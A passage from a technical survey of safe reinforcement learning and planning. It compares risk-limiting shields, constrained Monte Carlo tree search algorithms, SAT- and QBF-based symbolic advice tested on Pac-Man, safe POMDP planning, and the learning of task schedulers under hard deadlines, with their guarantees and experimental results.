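Heck and colleagues estimated the risk of the online and optimistic shields from simulated episodes of 50 steps, but computed the offline shield's risk exactly. The simulated figures probably miss some crashes after step 50. In power management, for instance, the optimistic shield blocked none of the greedy agent's actions, yet its simulated risk was 0.165, compared with an exact risk of 0.479 without a shield. The online shield's guarantee is proved, so it doesn't depend on these simulations.

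The new shields need more computation than the older ones but remain fast. In the slowest case in the main comparison, the online shield handled about 700 decisions per second, including the simulation, and no shield added more than 500 megabytes of memory. Longer episodes slow the online shield, to about 300 decisions per second on the small drone model with 200 steps. The offline shields used a million steps of data, but most came close to their final level after 40,000.

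Heck and colleagues also tried shields based only on the current state. These need less data because a choice added once applies every time the agent returns to that state. For the random agent in power management at ν = 0.05, such a shield allowed 99% of actions, compared with 84% for the offline shield that used the full history. But for the greedy agent on the small drone model at ν = 0.2, it allowed only 24%, compared with 66% for the full-history shield.

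### Why the two results do not conflict

The risk-budget shield makes every policy safe and, with exact values of V_min, allows every safe policy. This appears to be what Heck and colleagues proved impossible. In 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved both properties even for a version with uncertain transition probabilities.

In the two-sided example with ν = 0.5, an agent with a risk budget must declare a budget for each side before the coin toss, and the two budgets may average at most 0.5. Under policy A, the agent declares 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and under policy B it does the opposite. Policy C would need a budget of 1 on both sides, which averages 1, so the shield rejects it at the start. If an agent declares A's budgets and then tries to jump on the right, the shield blocks the jump because the budget there is 0. The impossibility proof depends on A and C looking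 identical when the agent arrives on the left, so it does not apply when the agent has to declare its budgets beforehand.

A shield for an agent that only outputs actions must choose the division itself. In this example, a saturated shield amounts to a fixed declaration of p on the left and 1 − p on the right, made without information about the agent's plans. If p = 1 and the agent follows policy B, the shield blocks a safe policy. The online shield bases the division on what the agent happens to try first.

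Declaring budgets works better for an agent that will learn its task from scratch, because the agent can learn which division earns the most reward. A finished agent whose policy is unknown needs one of Heck and colleagues' shields. If the policy is known and the model is small enough, a model checker can compute the policy's risk directly, and a policy that turns out to be safe needs no shield.

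As in the earlier example with two routes, the threshold limits only the risk before the coin toss, so both kinds of shield can let an agent following policy A crash for certain once it lands on the left. A designer who finds this unacceptable could cap the budgets, since the safety proof limits the remaining risk in each state to that state's budget. With a cap of 0.6 on both sides, the agent could jump with a probability of at most 0.6 on the left, leaving 0.4 for the right, and could no longer follow policy A or B exactly.

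## Tree search under a limit on cost or risk, from 2018

A shield blocks unsafe actions but leaves the planning to the agent. Monte Carlo tree search can account for a risk limit while planning, but plain UCT is not suited to this because it keeps one average reward per action and chooses the best action in each state separately. Under a risk limit, the best action in one state depends on how much risk the policy takes in other branches.

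Suppose a delivery drone meets a tailwind or a headwind with equal probability. In either wind it can land, which earns nothing and carries no risk, or fly on with a crash probability of 0.1. Flying on has an expected reward of 10 in a tailwind and 4 in a headwind. With the permitted risk ν = 0.05, the best policy flies on in a tailwind and lands in a headwind, for an expected reward of 5. It lands in a headwind only because flying on in a tailwind uses up the permitted risk. If the expected reward for flying on in a tailwind fell to 2, the best policy would land in a tailwind and fly on in a headwind, even though the rewards and risks in a headwind are unchanged.

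One possible fix is to block every action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit. The drone would then land in both winds, because 0.1 is more than 0.05. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) tested this rule on a problem in which a rover collects rocks on a grid. The rover's average total cost was between 12.7 and 16.3, although the limit was 1. Early estimates usually put every action above the limit, and the rover then chose at random.

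### Expected cost and failure probability

If the only cost is a one-time cost of 1 for failing, a limit on expected cost is the same as a limit on the probability of failure. Ayton and Williams (2018) use this equivalence in *Vulcan* to treat their problem as a constrained MDP.

A limit on expected cost differs from a limit on risk when costs can add up within a run. Suppose one warehouse robot collides once in 10% of its runs and another collides ten times in 1% of its runs, with no collisions in their other runs. Both average 0.1 collisions per run, so any limit on expected cost either allows both or rules out both. A 5% limit on the probability of any collision would rule out only the first robot.

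Discounting also makes expected cost differ from the probability of failure. If costs are discounted by 1% per step, a crash with a cost of 1 that is certain to happen after 200 steps counts as only 0.13. Lee and colleagues discount costs, so their limit does not by itself bound the probability of failure.

### Putting a price on cost

Lee and colleagues' algorithm, CC-POMCP, also works for agents that cannot fully observe the state. It gives cost a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and runs UCT on the value

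Q_R(s, a) − λ · Q_C(s, a)

where Q_R and Q_C are the average total reward and cost of the simulated runs. After each simulation, the program raises λ if the estimated cost at the root is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below.

At λ = 20, flying on is worth 8 in a tailwind and 2 in a headwind, so the drone flies on in both. Its expected cost is 0.1, which is above the limit, so λ rises. Any single value of λ between 40 and 100 coordinates the two branches, because flying on is then worthwhile only in a tailwind and the expected cost is exactly 0.05.

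Sometimes no fixed penalty singles out the best choice, as in the earlier example, where the best choice is to pick between the two routes with a fair coin. CC-POMCP's penalty settles at 40, where both routes have a value of 6. The program then mixes the actions whose values are nearly equal so that the expected cost matches the limit, which gives each route a probability of 0.5.

Lee and colleagues prove that the penalty weight would converge to its optimal value if the program could solve the penalised problem exactly after every adjustment. For the actual search, they prove only that each adjustment asymptotically goes in the right direction, unless the cost is already close to its limit. That proof assumes that UCT's error shrinks like (ln n)/n, which the original 2006 proof does not establish.

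In experiments on the largest rock-collecting problem, with 7.4 million states, the average cost was 0.69 against a limit of 1. Lee and colleagues also tested the video game Pong, with a cost for moving the paddle away from the centre. They described each state by 1,024 bits, which allows about 10³⁰⁸ combinations, though the game can reach only some of them. With limits of 100, 50 and 30, the average costs were 99.9, 50.0 and 30.4. With a limit of 20, the average cost was 25.4, more than a quarter above the limit, and the agent lost by about 20 points to 2.

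CC-POMCP also has a flaw that more simulation would not correct, in how it updates the remaining cost limit after each real step. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an action leads with equal probability to one of two states. In one state the agent always incurs a cost of 1, and in the other it can accept some cost in exchange for reward. If the limit on expected cost is 0.5, the unavoidable cost uses all of it, so the agent should incur no cost in the other state. CC-POMCP carries a limit of 0.5 into both states, for an expected cost of 0.75. Lee and colleagues describe in their text an update that depends on the state reached, but the algorithm they list uses one that does not.

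### Testing each path separately

Vulcan limits the probability of failure and avoids coordinating branches altogether. It requires the probability r_i that each step i on a path causes a failure. From these it computes the chance of surviving all n steps,

P = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_n)

and gives the path a score of (1 − P)/P. A path is acceptable if its score is at most ν.

Ayton and Williams prove that a policy's total risk is at most ν if every path it can take without failing has a score of at most ν. This holds because the policy's risk equals the average score over all paths, with failed paths counted as 0. They also allow the limit to rise with expected reward, provided it rises at a constant or slowing rate.

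The program can test a path independently of the rest of the policy, so it can use UCT with few changes. When a complete path fails the test, the program deletes the path's last action. If this leaves a state without actions, it also deletes the action that led to that state.

However, Vulcan cannot let one branch use risk that another leaves unused. Flying on has a score of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, so Vulcan makes the drone land in both winds and earn nothing. It also considers only deterministic policies.

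The loss was much smaller in Ayton and Williams' tests. They used a gambling problem with three machines, each of which may fail and end the game. For games of two to eight plays, the policy Vulcan converges to earned at most 3.3% less than the best policy without randomness. With ten plays, Vulcan needed 310 seconds to return a complete policy every time, and its reward averaged 1.2% below the optimum. An exact search method took 3,516 seconds.

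In the largest test, a vehicle explored a field for nine steps. With eight directions and four possible measurements at each step, there were 32⁹, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, possible histories. Vulcan returned a policy in three minutes. If Vulcan stops before completing a policy, however, the theorem covers only the part it has explored. In the gambling problem, short searches often returned incomplete policies and overestimated their reward.

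### Learning to predict risk

*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) presents RAlph, a program that combines tree search with learning. RAlph follows the design of AlphaZero, which played board games by searching ahead and learning to judge the positions it reached. RAlph learns to predict the reward and the risk from each state at the bottom of its search tree. A linear program then finds the mix of actions with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted risk is at most ν.

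The linear program considers all branches together, so it would find the drone's best policy if the predictions were accurate. But there is no bound on their error, and Brázdil and colleagues acknowledge that using predictions loses the formal guarantee.

After each step, RAlph updates the risk limit, much as a shield updates a risk budget. If the limit is 0.6 and the agent survives an action that fails with probability 0.5, the new limit is 0.2, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

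When an action has several safe outcomes, RAlph assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible after those that did not occur. This assumption could let the drone fly on in both winds, with twice the permitted risk. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield makes the same assumption and has the same weakness.

Brázdil and colleagues tested RAlph on mazes with gold and traps and on a gambling problem, and it stayed within its limits. The largest maze had only 5 by 5 squares but 6.55 million states, because each piece of gold doubles the number of states. The table shows the results for this maze over 1,000 runs per limit.

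| Permitted risk | Measured risk | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,270 |
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 1,311 |
| 1 (no limit) | 0.110 | 1,276 |

RAlph earned more with a limit of 0.1 than with none, possibly because the limit kept the search away from risky paths that were not worth exploring. The measured risk was also within the limit in all the other tests, but even if none of 1,000 runs fails, the true risk could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence.

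An earlier algorithm, RAMCP, uses a similar linear program but no learned predictions. In a maze with 1,136 states and a limit of 0.1, it failed in 65% of runs.

### Keeping the whole trade-off

Threshold UCT stores a Pareto curve for every state in its tree, instead of searching for a single weight on cost. The curve gives the highest expected reward for each level of expected cost. Because the agent can randomize, the curve consists of straight segments, and the program needs to store only its corners.

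Suppose the drone can choose between a nearby order, which earns 2 without risk, and a distant order, on which it meets one of the two winds. Writing each corner as (cost, reward), the program works up from the bottom of the tree:

1. In a tailwind, the corners are (0, 0) for landing and (0.1, 10) for flying on. In a headwind, they are (0, 0) and (0.1, 4).
2. For the distant order, the program averages one corner from each wind. Landing in both gives (0, 0), flying on only in a tailwind gives (0.05, 5), and flying on in both gives (0.1, 7). It discards flying on only in a headwind, which gives (0.05, 2), because (0.05, 5) has the same cost and a higher reward.
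3. At the root, it adds (0, 2) for the nearby order and discards (0, 0). The remaining corners are (0, 2), (0.05, 5) and (0.1, 7).

To choose an action, the program finds the corners with costs just below and just above the limit, then picks between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected cost equal the limit. With a limit of 0.02, these corners are (0, 2) and (0.05, 5). The drone takes the distant order with probability 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 and the nearby one otherwise, so its expected reward is 3.2.

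The program then updates the limit. If the drone draws the distant order, the limit becomes 0.05, the cost of that corner. The corner came from flying on in a tailwind and landing in a headwind, so the limit becomes 0.1 if the drone meets a tailwind and 0 if it meets a headwind. A limit of 0.1 is five times the original, but the drone has only a 20% chance of receiving it, so the expected cost is still 0.02. CC-POMCP would keep the limit at 0.05 in either wind, so the drone would fly on half of the time in each, and the distant order would earn 3.5 instead of 5.

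In general, the program also subtracts any cost the agent has just incurred and adjusts for discounting. If the limit is higher than any cost on the curve, the program spreads the surplus over the possible outcomes in case its estimates are too low. If the limit is below every cost on the curve, it picks the action with the lowest expected cost. During the search, a bonus lowers the estimated cost and raises the estimated reward of rarely tried actions.

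Kurečka and colleagues prove that if some policy meets the limit, then for any margin ε, enough simulations per decision will keep Threshold UCT's expected cost below the limit plus ε. This holds even if the program has to estimate the transition probabilities from its own simulations. The theorem does not specify how many simulations are enough or cover reward.

### Threshold UCT in tests

Kurečka and colleagues compared the algorithms on grids with gold and traps, and on a model of Manhattan. In the grids, a fatal trap has some probability of ending the run at a cost of 1, so the expected cost is the probability of failure. A costly trap adds a fixed cost each time and lets the robot continue. In the Manhattan model, a vehicle accepts or declines maintenance jobs and incurs a cost of 0.1 for arriving late.

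They ran each combination of map, limit and other settings 300 times. For the longest search time tested, the table gives the share of combinations whose average cost was within the limit and the average number of simulations per decision.

| Test | States | Within limit, Threshold UCT | Within limit, CC-POMCP | Simulations, Threshold UCT | Simulations, CC-POMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, fatal traps | 10³ | 78% | 59% | 705 | 2,298 |
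| Large grid, fatal traps | 10¹⁷ | 76% | 77% | 1,017 | 2,634 |
| Small grid, costly traps | 10³ | 96% | 92% | 574 | 2,117 |
| Large grid, costly traps | 10¹⁷ | 81% | 91% | 1,042 | 2,587 |
| Manhattan | 10²¹ | 75% | 94% | 387 | 349 |

In Manhattan, CC-POMCP stayed within the limit more often than Threshold UCT because it declined almost every job. Threshold UCT collected up to ten times as much reward. RAMCP, which doesn't consider cost while building its tree, stayed within the limit in only 25% of the combinations.

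Threshold UCT is designed to use its whole limit, so some of its average costs may have landed just above it by chance. Kurečka and colleagues therefore also used a looser criterion, that the cost be significantly below the limit plus 0.05. Threshold UCT met this in 87% of combinations on the small grid with fatal traps, 94% on the large one, and 99% or more in the other tests. But the allowance is generous when the limit is 0 or 0.15.

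None of these tests involved very rare failures. Simulations tend to miss such failures, and a missed failure adds no cost to the Pareto curves. In the tests, a fatal trap destroyed the robot with a probability of at least 0.02.

### Later work on tail costs and model error

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, limit the average cost of the worst runs, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), instead of the average cost of all runs. Over the worst 1% of runs, the CVaR is 1 for the warehouse robot with occasional single collisions and 10 for the robot with rare series of ten. If the only cost is 1 for a crash, a limit on CVaR is equivalent to a limit on the crash probability. For example, limiting the average over the worst 10% of runs to 0.5 limits the crash probability to 0.05.

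CVaR-MCTS uses a Lagrange multiplier, as CC-POMCP does. Its stated PAC guarantee is that if the estimated tail cost meets the limit after enough visits, the true tail cost exceeds the limit by at most ε with probability at least 1 − κ. For the worst 10% of runs, with ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.05, the formula requires about 148,000 visits to each state inside the tree. The formula does not include the number of steps, although the total cost can grow with the number of steps, so the requirement may be too low for long runs. A second version, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin that shrinks as visits accumulate.

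In a driving simulator, W-MCTS had the highest rewards and the lowest tail costs of seven methods. The limit was 0.2 per step, or 4 over a 20-step run. The reported tail costs range from 0.24 to 0.79, but it is unclear whether they are totals or averages per step. Every method, including plain MCTS, met the limit if they are totals, but none did if they are averages per step.

*Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2026) extends the idea of a Pareto curve to robots with continuous motion. It aims to find a set of plans that approximates the whole trade-off between risk and cost, so that a user need not fix a limit beforehand. It again defines success by what happens as the number of iterations goes to infinity, and it allows a fixed error in the risk.

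Other recent methods handle simulators that do not match reality. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) plan for errors in transitions and rewards, and prove that the estimated value at the root still converges at the n^(−1/2) rate. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) computes its guarantee from the partly built tree by accounting for the probability of outcomes the search has not explored. These guarantees concern the value of a decision. A similar calculation for cost could give a planner a bound on risk at the moment it has to act. Threshold UCT's theorem does not provide such a bound.

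## Tree search restricted to safe actions, from 2020

A planner that estimates risk from simulations can overlook a rare failure. If it also has the rules of the system, it can work out which actions have any chance of leading to a bad state. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2020) used logical formulas, called symbolic advice, to keep a tree search away from such actions.

### Selection advice and simulation advice

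Advice is a logical formula that is true or false for each finite path. In Pac-Man, the formula might state that Pac-Man touches no ghost during the next H steps. The program can use advice at two points in Monte Carlo tree search. Selection advice removes actions from the tree, so UCT chooses only among the rest. With simulation advice, the program gives a new state its first value using only random runs that satisfy the formula. If it finds none after a limited number of tries, it sets the value to 0, the lowest possible.

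Simulation advice gives the more optimistic value estimates of the two, because it keeps runs in which Pac-Man survived by luck. Suppose a move leads straight to capture by a ghost, worth 0, with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a run worth 0.8. The move's true value is 0.08, but the average over the runs that are kept is 0.8.

### Two conditions on selection advice

Selection advice must be enforceable, meaning that the agent can make the formula true whatever the random outcomes. Such advice keeps or removes each action together with all its possible outcomes. In one position on the small Pac-Man grid, moving left is harmless if a certain ghost goes up, but Pac-Man may lose if the ghost moves differently. Enforceable advice must remove this move, even though the path in which the ghost goes up satisfies the formula.

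Without this condition, the search could converge to a bad action. Suppose a gamble earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise crashes and earns 0, while a safe action always earns 0.5. If the program deleted only the crash from the tree and rescaled the remaining probability to 1, the gamble would appear to be worth 1, and more simulations would not correct the error.

Every safety formula has a largest enforceable part, because the union of two enforceable sets of paths is also enforceable. A safety game has a most permissive strategy for the same reason. The largest enforceable part may be empty, for instance when ghosts have surrounded Pac-Man.

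The second condition is that the advice keeps an optimal policy for the chosen horizon. In the earlier example, a shortcut earns 0.9 but crashes on one trip in 10,000, and a detour always earns 0.8. Advice against any possible crash removes the shortcut, so the search converges to 0.8, although the best expected reward is 0.89991. With a penalty of 1,000 for crashing, the detour is optimal and the advice keeps it.

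Busatto-Gaston and colleagues note that a large enough penalty for losing ensures this condition in Pac-Man, but the game's 500-point penalty may not be large enough. For a player who would otherwise win, a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing lowers the expected score by about one point, as much as a single step does. A move with that risk would be worth taking if it saved two steps, but the advice could rule it out.

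When both conditions hold, the pruned tree is a smaller MDP with the same optimal value, and its best actions are also best in the original. UCT with selection advice is equivalent to ordinary UCT on this smaller MDP, so a convergence theorem for UCT also applies here. Simulation advice needs no conditions, because it affects only the first value of each state. After n visits, an error in that value shifts the state's average by at most 1/n.

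The theorem in the 2020 paper gives the rate (ln n)/n, so it has the same gap as the original proof for UCT. In slides from 2021, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues acknowledge the gap and point to the polynomial bonus of Shah and colleagues. Pac-Man's ghosts move at random, so the repair also needs a version for random transitions, such as the one by Cömer and colleagues. Because the pruned tree is an ordinary MDP, the same argument should work with these newer theorems. The gap affects only reward, because the selection advice excludes unsafe actions from the first simulation onwards, however slowly the search converges.

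### Checking safety without listing states

To apply the advice, the program must determine which actions are safe in a model with far too many states to list. It translates the next few steps of the game into a formula of true-or-false variables, some of which record where Pac-Man and the ghosts are at each step. One part of the formula encodes the rules, for example that if Pac-Man is on a certain square and moves right, he is on the next square one step later. The other part encodes the condition that Pac-Man and a ghost are never in the same place.

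A SAT solver is a program that searches for values that make such a formula true. Each solution describes one safe path. The formula grows in proportion to the number of steps, although the number of paths grows exponentially. For simulation advice, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues used UniGen, which draws solutions almost uniformly at random.

A single safe path is not enough for selection advice, because the ghosts may not follow it. The program needs a quantified Boolean formula (QBF), which can also contain "for every" and "there is". An action a₀ is safe for h steps if

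for every s₁ there is an a₁ such that for every s₂ there is an a₂ … such that for every s_h the path is safe

where s₁ is any state that a₀ may lead to, s₂ any state that a₁ may lead to, and so on. A QBF solver decides whether this statement is true. In effect, it solves a safety game that starts in the current state and ends after h steps.

The choice of h affects which actions the advice allows. With h = 2, the advice would let the rover turn onto the gravel track, three steps from the ravine, but with h = 3 it would not.

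Each switch between "for every" and "there is" can make the formula much harder to solve. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues therefore checked safety only three steps ahead in Pac-Man, although the search looked 10 steps ahead. They also left out the pills and any ghost too far away to matter. With one ghost and no dead ends, even a one-step check ensures permanent safety, because every safe position has a move that leads only to safe positions. This may not be true with several ghosts.

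### The Pac-Man experiments

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues also used a large grid of 27 by 28 squares, which has about 10²³ states, compared with 10¹⁶ for the small grid. For each decision, the search added at most 100 states to its tree and simulated 100 random runs from each. Random ghosts chose among the legal directions with equal probability. A chasing ghost moved towards Pac-Man with probability 0.9 and randomly otherwise. If no action was safe for three steps, the program allowed all of them.

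The table gives the results over 100 games. A game counted as undecided if Pac-Man had neither won nor lost after 300 steps.

| Grid and ghosts | Player | Wins | Losses | Undecided | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 4 random | Plain MCTS | 17% | 59% | 24% | −215 |
| | Selection advice | 25% | 54% | 21% | −146 |
| | Simulation advice | 71% | 29% | 0% | 292 |
| | Both | 85% | 15% | 0% | 469 |
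| | Humans | 44% | 56% | 0% | 58 |
| Small, 3 random and 1 chasing | Plain MCTS | 11% | 85% | 4% | −340 |
| | Selection advice | 16% | 82% | 2% | −291 |
| | Simulation advice | 27% | 70% | 3% | −147 |
| | Both | 33% | 66% | 1% | −92 |
| | Humans | 24% | 76% | 0% | −166 |
| Large, 4 random | Plain MCTS | 1% | 10% | 89% | −183 |
| | Both | 95% | 5% | 0% | 517 |

Most of the improvement came from simulation advice, which provides no guarantees. Selection advice alone raised the win rate on the small grid from 17% to 25%, which could be due to chance. Simulation advice probably helped more because random moves soon lead into a ghost, so simulations without advice make most positions look equally bad. On the large grid, plain MCTS lost only 10% of games but rarely ate all the pills in time.

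The human players could slow the game down, so their results did not depend on quick reactions. The guided search clearly beat the human players when the ghosts moved randomly. Its lead of 33% to 24% with a chasing ghost could be due to chance.

Plain MCTS took about 200 seconds per move on both grids, because it searches only the next 10 steps, whatever the total number of states. MCTS with both kinds of advice took about three times as long, so a game of 300 steps would last about two days. Plain MCTS given the same time per move won only 26% of games on the small grid. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues reduced the time with advice to five seconds per move on a laptop by simulating less, and it still won 76% of games.

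These results also show that the selection advice guarantees little. If some action is safe for three steps, the chosen move cannot lead to immediate capture, and it leaves Pac-Man a way to stay safe for two more steps. But the next position may have no action that is safe for three steps. The program then stops pruning, even if some action is safe for two steps, and may not choose that action. It could avoid this by pruning with the longest horizon for which a safe action exists.

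The advice doesn't limit the overall risk either. The best version lost 15 of 100 games against random ghosts on the small grid, which is consistent with a true risk between about 9% and 24%.

### Training a network to imitate the search

In 2023, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no safety check with probabilities. For each action, the model checker Storm computes the highest probability of surviving the next H steps. The advice keeps an action if this probability is at least t times that of the safest action, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. At least one action always remains, even when none is certainly safe. Storm needs only a small model, which covers the positions that Pac-Man and the ghosts can reach in H steps and leaves out the pills.

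This rule resembles a δ-shield, but it compares survival probabilities instead of risks. If two actions have survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, a threshold of t = 0.9 allows both, although the second is 10 times as risky. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 would block the second.

With H = 8 and t = 1, the advice took eight seconds per decision on top of nine seconds for the search. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict the survival probabilities, which it does in three milliseconds. They used a variant of DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method for training a network to imitate an expert:

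1. Train the network on an initial set of positions.
2. Let it play 4,000 games.
3. Compare its predictions with Storm's in the positions it reached, and add a position to the training data if any prediction is off by more than 0.2.
4. Retrain the network and repeat.

An agent that always took the action the first network predicted to be safest survived 300 steps in 9% of games. With the fifth network it survived in 58%, and with Storm's exact probabilities in 70%. With a network trained on an equally large set of random positions, it survived in only 18%, perhaps because the positions that decide a game rarely appear in random data.

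Chakraborty and colleagues decided when to stop training by measuring results over whole games instead of the accuracy of individual predictions. A network for Frozen Lake might choose correctly in every cell except one, where it steps into a hole. Its accuracy would be almost perfect, but it could lose most games if its route passed through that cell. Statistical model checking bounds the error in the measured win rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 games are enough to estimate the true win rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

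The network then guided tree search on the small Pac-Man grid, with t = 0.9 to allow for errors in its predictions. Every version in the table also filtered its simulations for safety, so the first row is not comparable with plain MCTS in the 2020 experiments.

| Selection advice | Wins in 100 games | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 9 s |
| Storm, current state only | 90% | 17 s |
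| Network, current state only | 71% | about 9 s |
| Network, every state in the tree | 87% | about 9 s |

The network was less reliable than Storm, but it was fast enough to use throughout the tree, which made up for most of the difference. Generating the data and training the network took 9,000 hours of processor time. The network saves eight seconds per decision, so it takes about four million decisions, or 40,000 games, to save that much time.

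Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a second network to imitate the whole guided search, so that it could play without searching. This network won 64% of games, compared with 87% for the search.

Frozen Lake is small enough for Storm to compute the optimal policy, so a network that imitates this policy can be compared with the policy itself. On 1,000 random layouts of 10 by 10 cells, the optimal policy won 93% of games and the network won 81%. Tree search won 77%, less than this network, and a network trained on the tree search's decisions won 69%.

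Imitation also gives up the remaining guarantee, because Storm identifies the action with the highest probability of surviving eight steps, while the network's error has no proved limit. A user can still test the finished policy, and testing is much faster when the policy is fast. Estimating its risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 games. At around 100 decisions per game, this would take more than six months on one processor with a search that takes nine seconds per decision, but about an hour and a half with a network that takes three milliseconds, not counting the time to simulate the game. Heck and colleagues accordingly describe symbolic advice as a shield built on the fly that can provide statistical safety guarantees.

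### Agents that cannot see their exact state

Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, restricted tree search for agents with noisy sensors. Such an agent tracks the set of states it might be in. Before the search begins, a SAT solver computes a collection of these sets from which some policy certainly avoids every bad state and reaches the target with probability 1. The search may only use actions that keep the agent within this collection. For example, suppose a robot is in column 2 or 3 of a grid, and moving east takes it one or two columns further. It could hit an obstacle in column 5, so the search must not move it east.

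Sheng and colleagues compared pruning only the agent's next action with pruning at every simulated step. They tested nine models, the largest with 1.2 million states. The agent entered bad states between 0.5 and 192 times per run on average without pruning, and never with it. For three models, the solver could not finish within an hour, but it succeeded after they divided the models into smaller parts, such as the rooms of a building.

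Pruning at every step usually earned more reward than pruning only the next action. On the largest model, the agent averaged 540 with pruning at every step and −119 with pruning of only the next action. When only the next action is pruned, the search estimates each action's value partly from simulated futures that the safety rule would later forbid. The unrestricted search earned 1,008 on this model, but it entered bad states.

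Each average covers only 10 runs, and 10 runs without a failure are consistent with a risk of up to 26% at 95% confidence. The case for safety therefore depends on the solver's calculation, which requires a correct set of possible states. The program approximates this set by sampling. If the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in a particular state, 10,000 independent samples miss that state 37% of the time. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem for pruning the next action and say that the sample must be large enough. Pruning during simulation has a similar weakness, because the program checks only the outcomes that the simulator produces.

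Other work uses logic mainly to make the search more efficient. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) learns logical rules that give a planner sequences of actions to try. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) proves that a search that merges copies of the same state converges in MDPs with random transitions. Such merging could also save work in a pruned tree. Chakraborty's doctoral thesis (2022) applies guided search to job scheduling as well as to the two games.

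## The task-scheduling study of 2021

In the Pac-Man experiments, the guided search used a known model of how the ghosts moved, and its safety check covered only the next three steps. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues overcame both limitations in a different problem, where a computer has to decide at each moment which of several programs to run. Their scheduler learns the probabilities from observation, and a safety game ensures that it never misses a critical deadline, even while it is learning. The largest system in their tests had about 10³⁰ states. The scheduler is also meant to keep the penalties for less important delays low, but the guarantee for this is much weaker.

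### Hard and soft tasks

Geeraerts, Guha and Raskin (2018) introduced the scheduling model in *Safe and Optimal Scheduling for Hard and Soft Tasks*. A single processor serves several tasks in discrete time steps, called ticks. Each task keeps producing jobs, and each job needs a random number of ticks on the processor before a fixed deadline. The time until the task's next job is also random. The scheduler may interrupt a job and resume it later, but a job's total running time is unknown until it finishes. A job never needs more ticks than its deadline allows, and the next job never arrives before that deadline, so each task has at most one job waiting.

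Missing a hard task's deadline leads to a bad state, and the risk threshold ν is 0. Missing a soft task's deadline incurs a fixed cost. In a car, the braking program might be a hard task and the map display a soft one. The goal is to find a scheduler with the lowest mean cost among those that never miss a hard deadline. The mean cost is the average cost per tick over an infinite run.

In the study's main example, a hard job and a soft job arrive together every three ticks, and both have a deadline of two ticks. The hard job needs one tick. The soft job needs one tick with probability 0.4 and two ticks with probability 0.6, and missing its deadline incurs a cost of 10. The hard job must get one of the two available ticks, which leaves one for the soft job. The soft job therefore misses its deadline with probability 0.6, and the mean cost is 0.6 × 10 / 3 = 2. Either job can go first, as long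 as the scheduler switches after one tick. A scheduler that never runs the soft job is also safe, but its mean cost is 10/3 ≈ 3.33.

Each state of the MDP records, for every task, how much work the current job may still need, the time to its deadline and the possible times until the next job. If running times are at most 4 ticks and jobs arrive at most 14 ticks apart, each task has roughly 5 × 15 = 75 combinations of these values, so 16 such tasks have roughly 75¹⁶, or about 10³⁰.

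Geeraerts and colleagues proved that the scheduling problem is PP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as deciding whether more than half of all assignments make a logical formula true. An exact method that is fast on every system is therefore unlikely to exist. Their prototype built the MDP and passed it to the model checker Storm. In slides from 2021, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues put the limit of this approach at three or four tasks, or about a million states.

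### Learning tasks instead of transitions

The 2018 work assumed that the scheduler is given every distribution. In the 2021 study, it is given only the deadlines and the possible running times and arrival gaps, and it has to learn how likely each running time and gap is.

The tasks are independent, so every transition probability in the MDP is a product of probabilities that belong to single tasks. For example, if one job finishes in the next tick with probability 0.4 and another task produces a new job with probability 0.5, both happen with probability 0.2, whatever the other 14 tasks are doing. An observed running time is therefore equally informative in every state. The system with 16 tasks has only 32 distributions to learn, two for each task, whereas learning each transition separately would be infeasible with 10³⁰ states. An MDP that splits into parts like this is called a factored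 MDP.

The saving depends on the tasks being independent. If one event tends to trigger jobs of two tasks at the same time, multiplying their separate probabilities gives the wrong joint probability, and more data will not correct the error.

To learn a distribution with d possible values, the study uses Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the values. With confidence 1 − κ, every estimated probability is within ε of the true one after

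d · ⌈ln(2d/κ) / (2ε²)⌉

samples. The brackets mean rounding up. The formula also requires ε to be smaller than the smallest positive probability, which ensures that every possible value has appeared at least once. The factor d in front is unnecessary. It would be needed if each value required its own samples, but a single observed running time counts as evidence for or against all d values.

Theorem 1 applies this to systems with soft tasks only. Let m be the number of tasks, a the longest possible gap between two jobs of the same task, and d the largest number of values in any distribution. A program can then learn all 2m distributions within

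m · a · d · ⌈ln(4dm/κ) / (2ε²)⌉

ticks. It works through the tasks one at a time and always runs the current task's job when there is one. The job then finishes before its deadline, so each sample takes at most a ticks. The number of states does not appear in the formula. With six tasks, four values per distribution, gaps of up to 14 ticks and ε = κ = 0.05, the theorem gives about 508,000 ticks, or a quarter of that without the unnecessary factor. In an experiment with six soft tasks, the estimates came close to the true distributions within about 8,000 ticks.

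### Learning without missing a hard deadline

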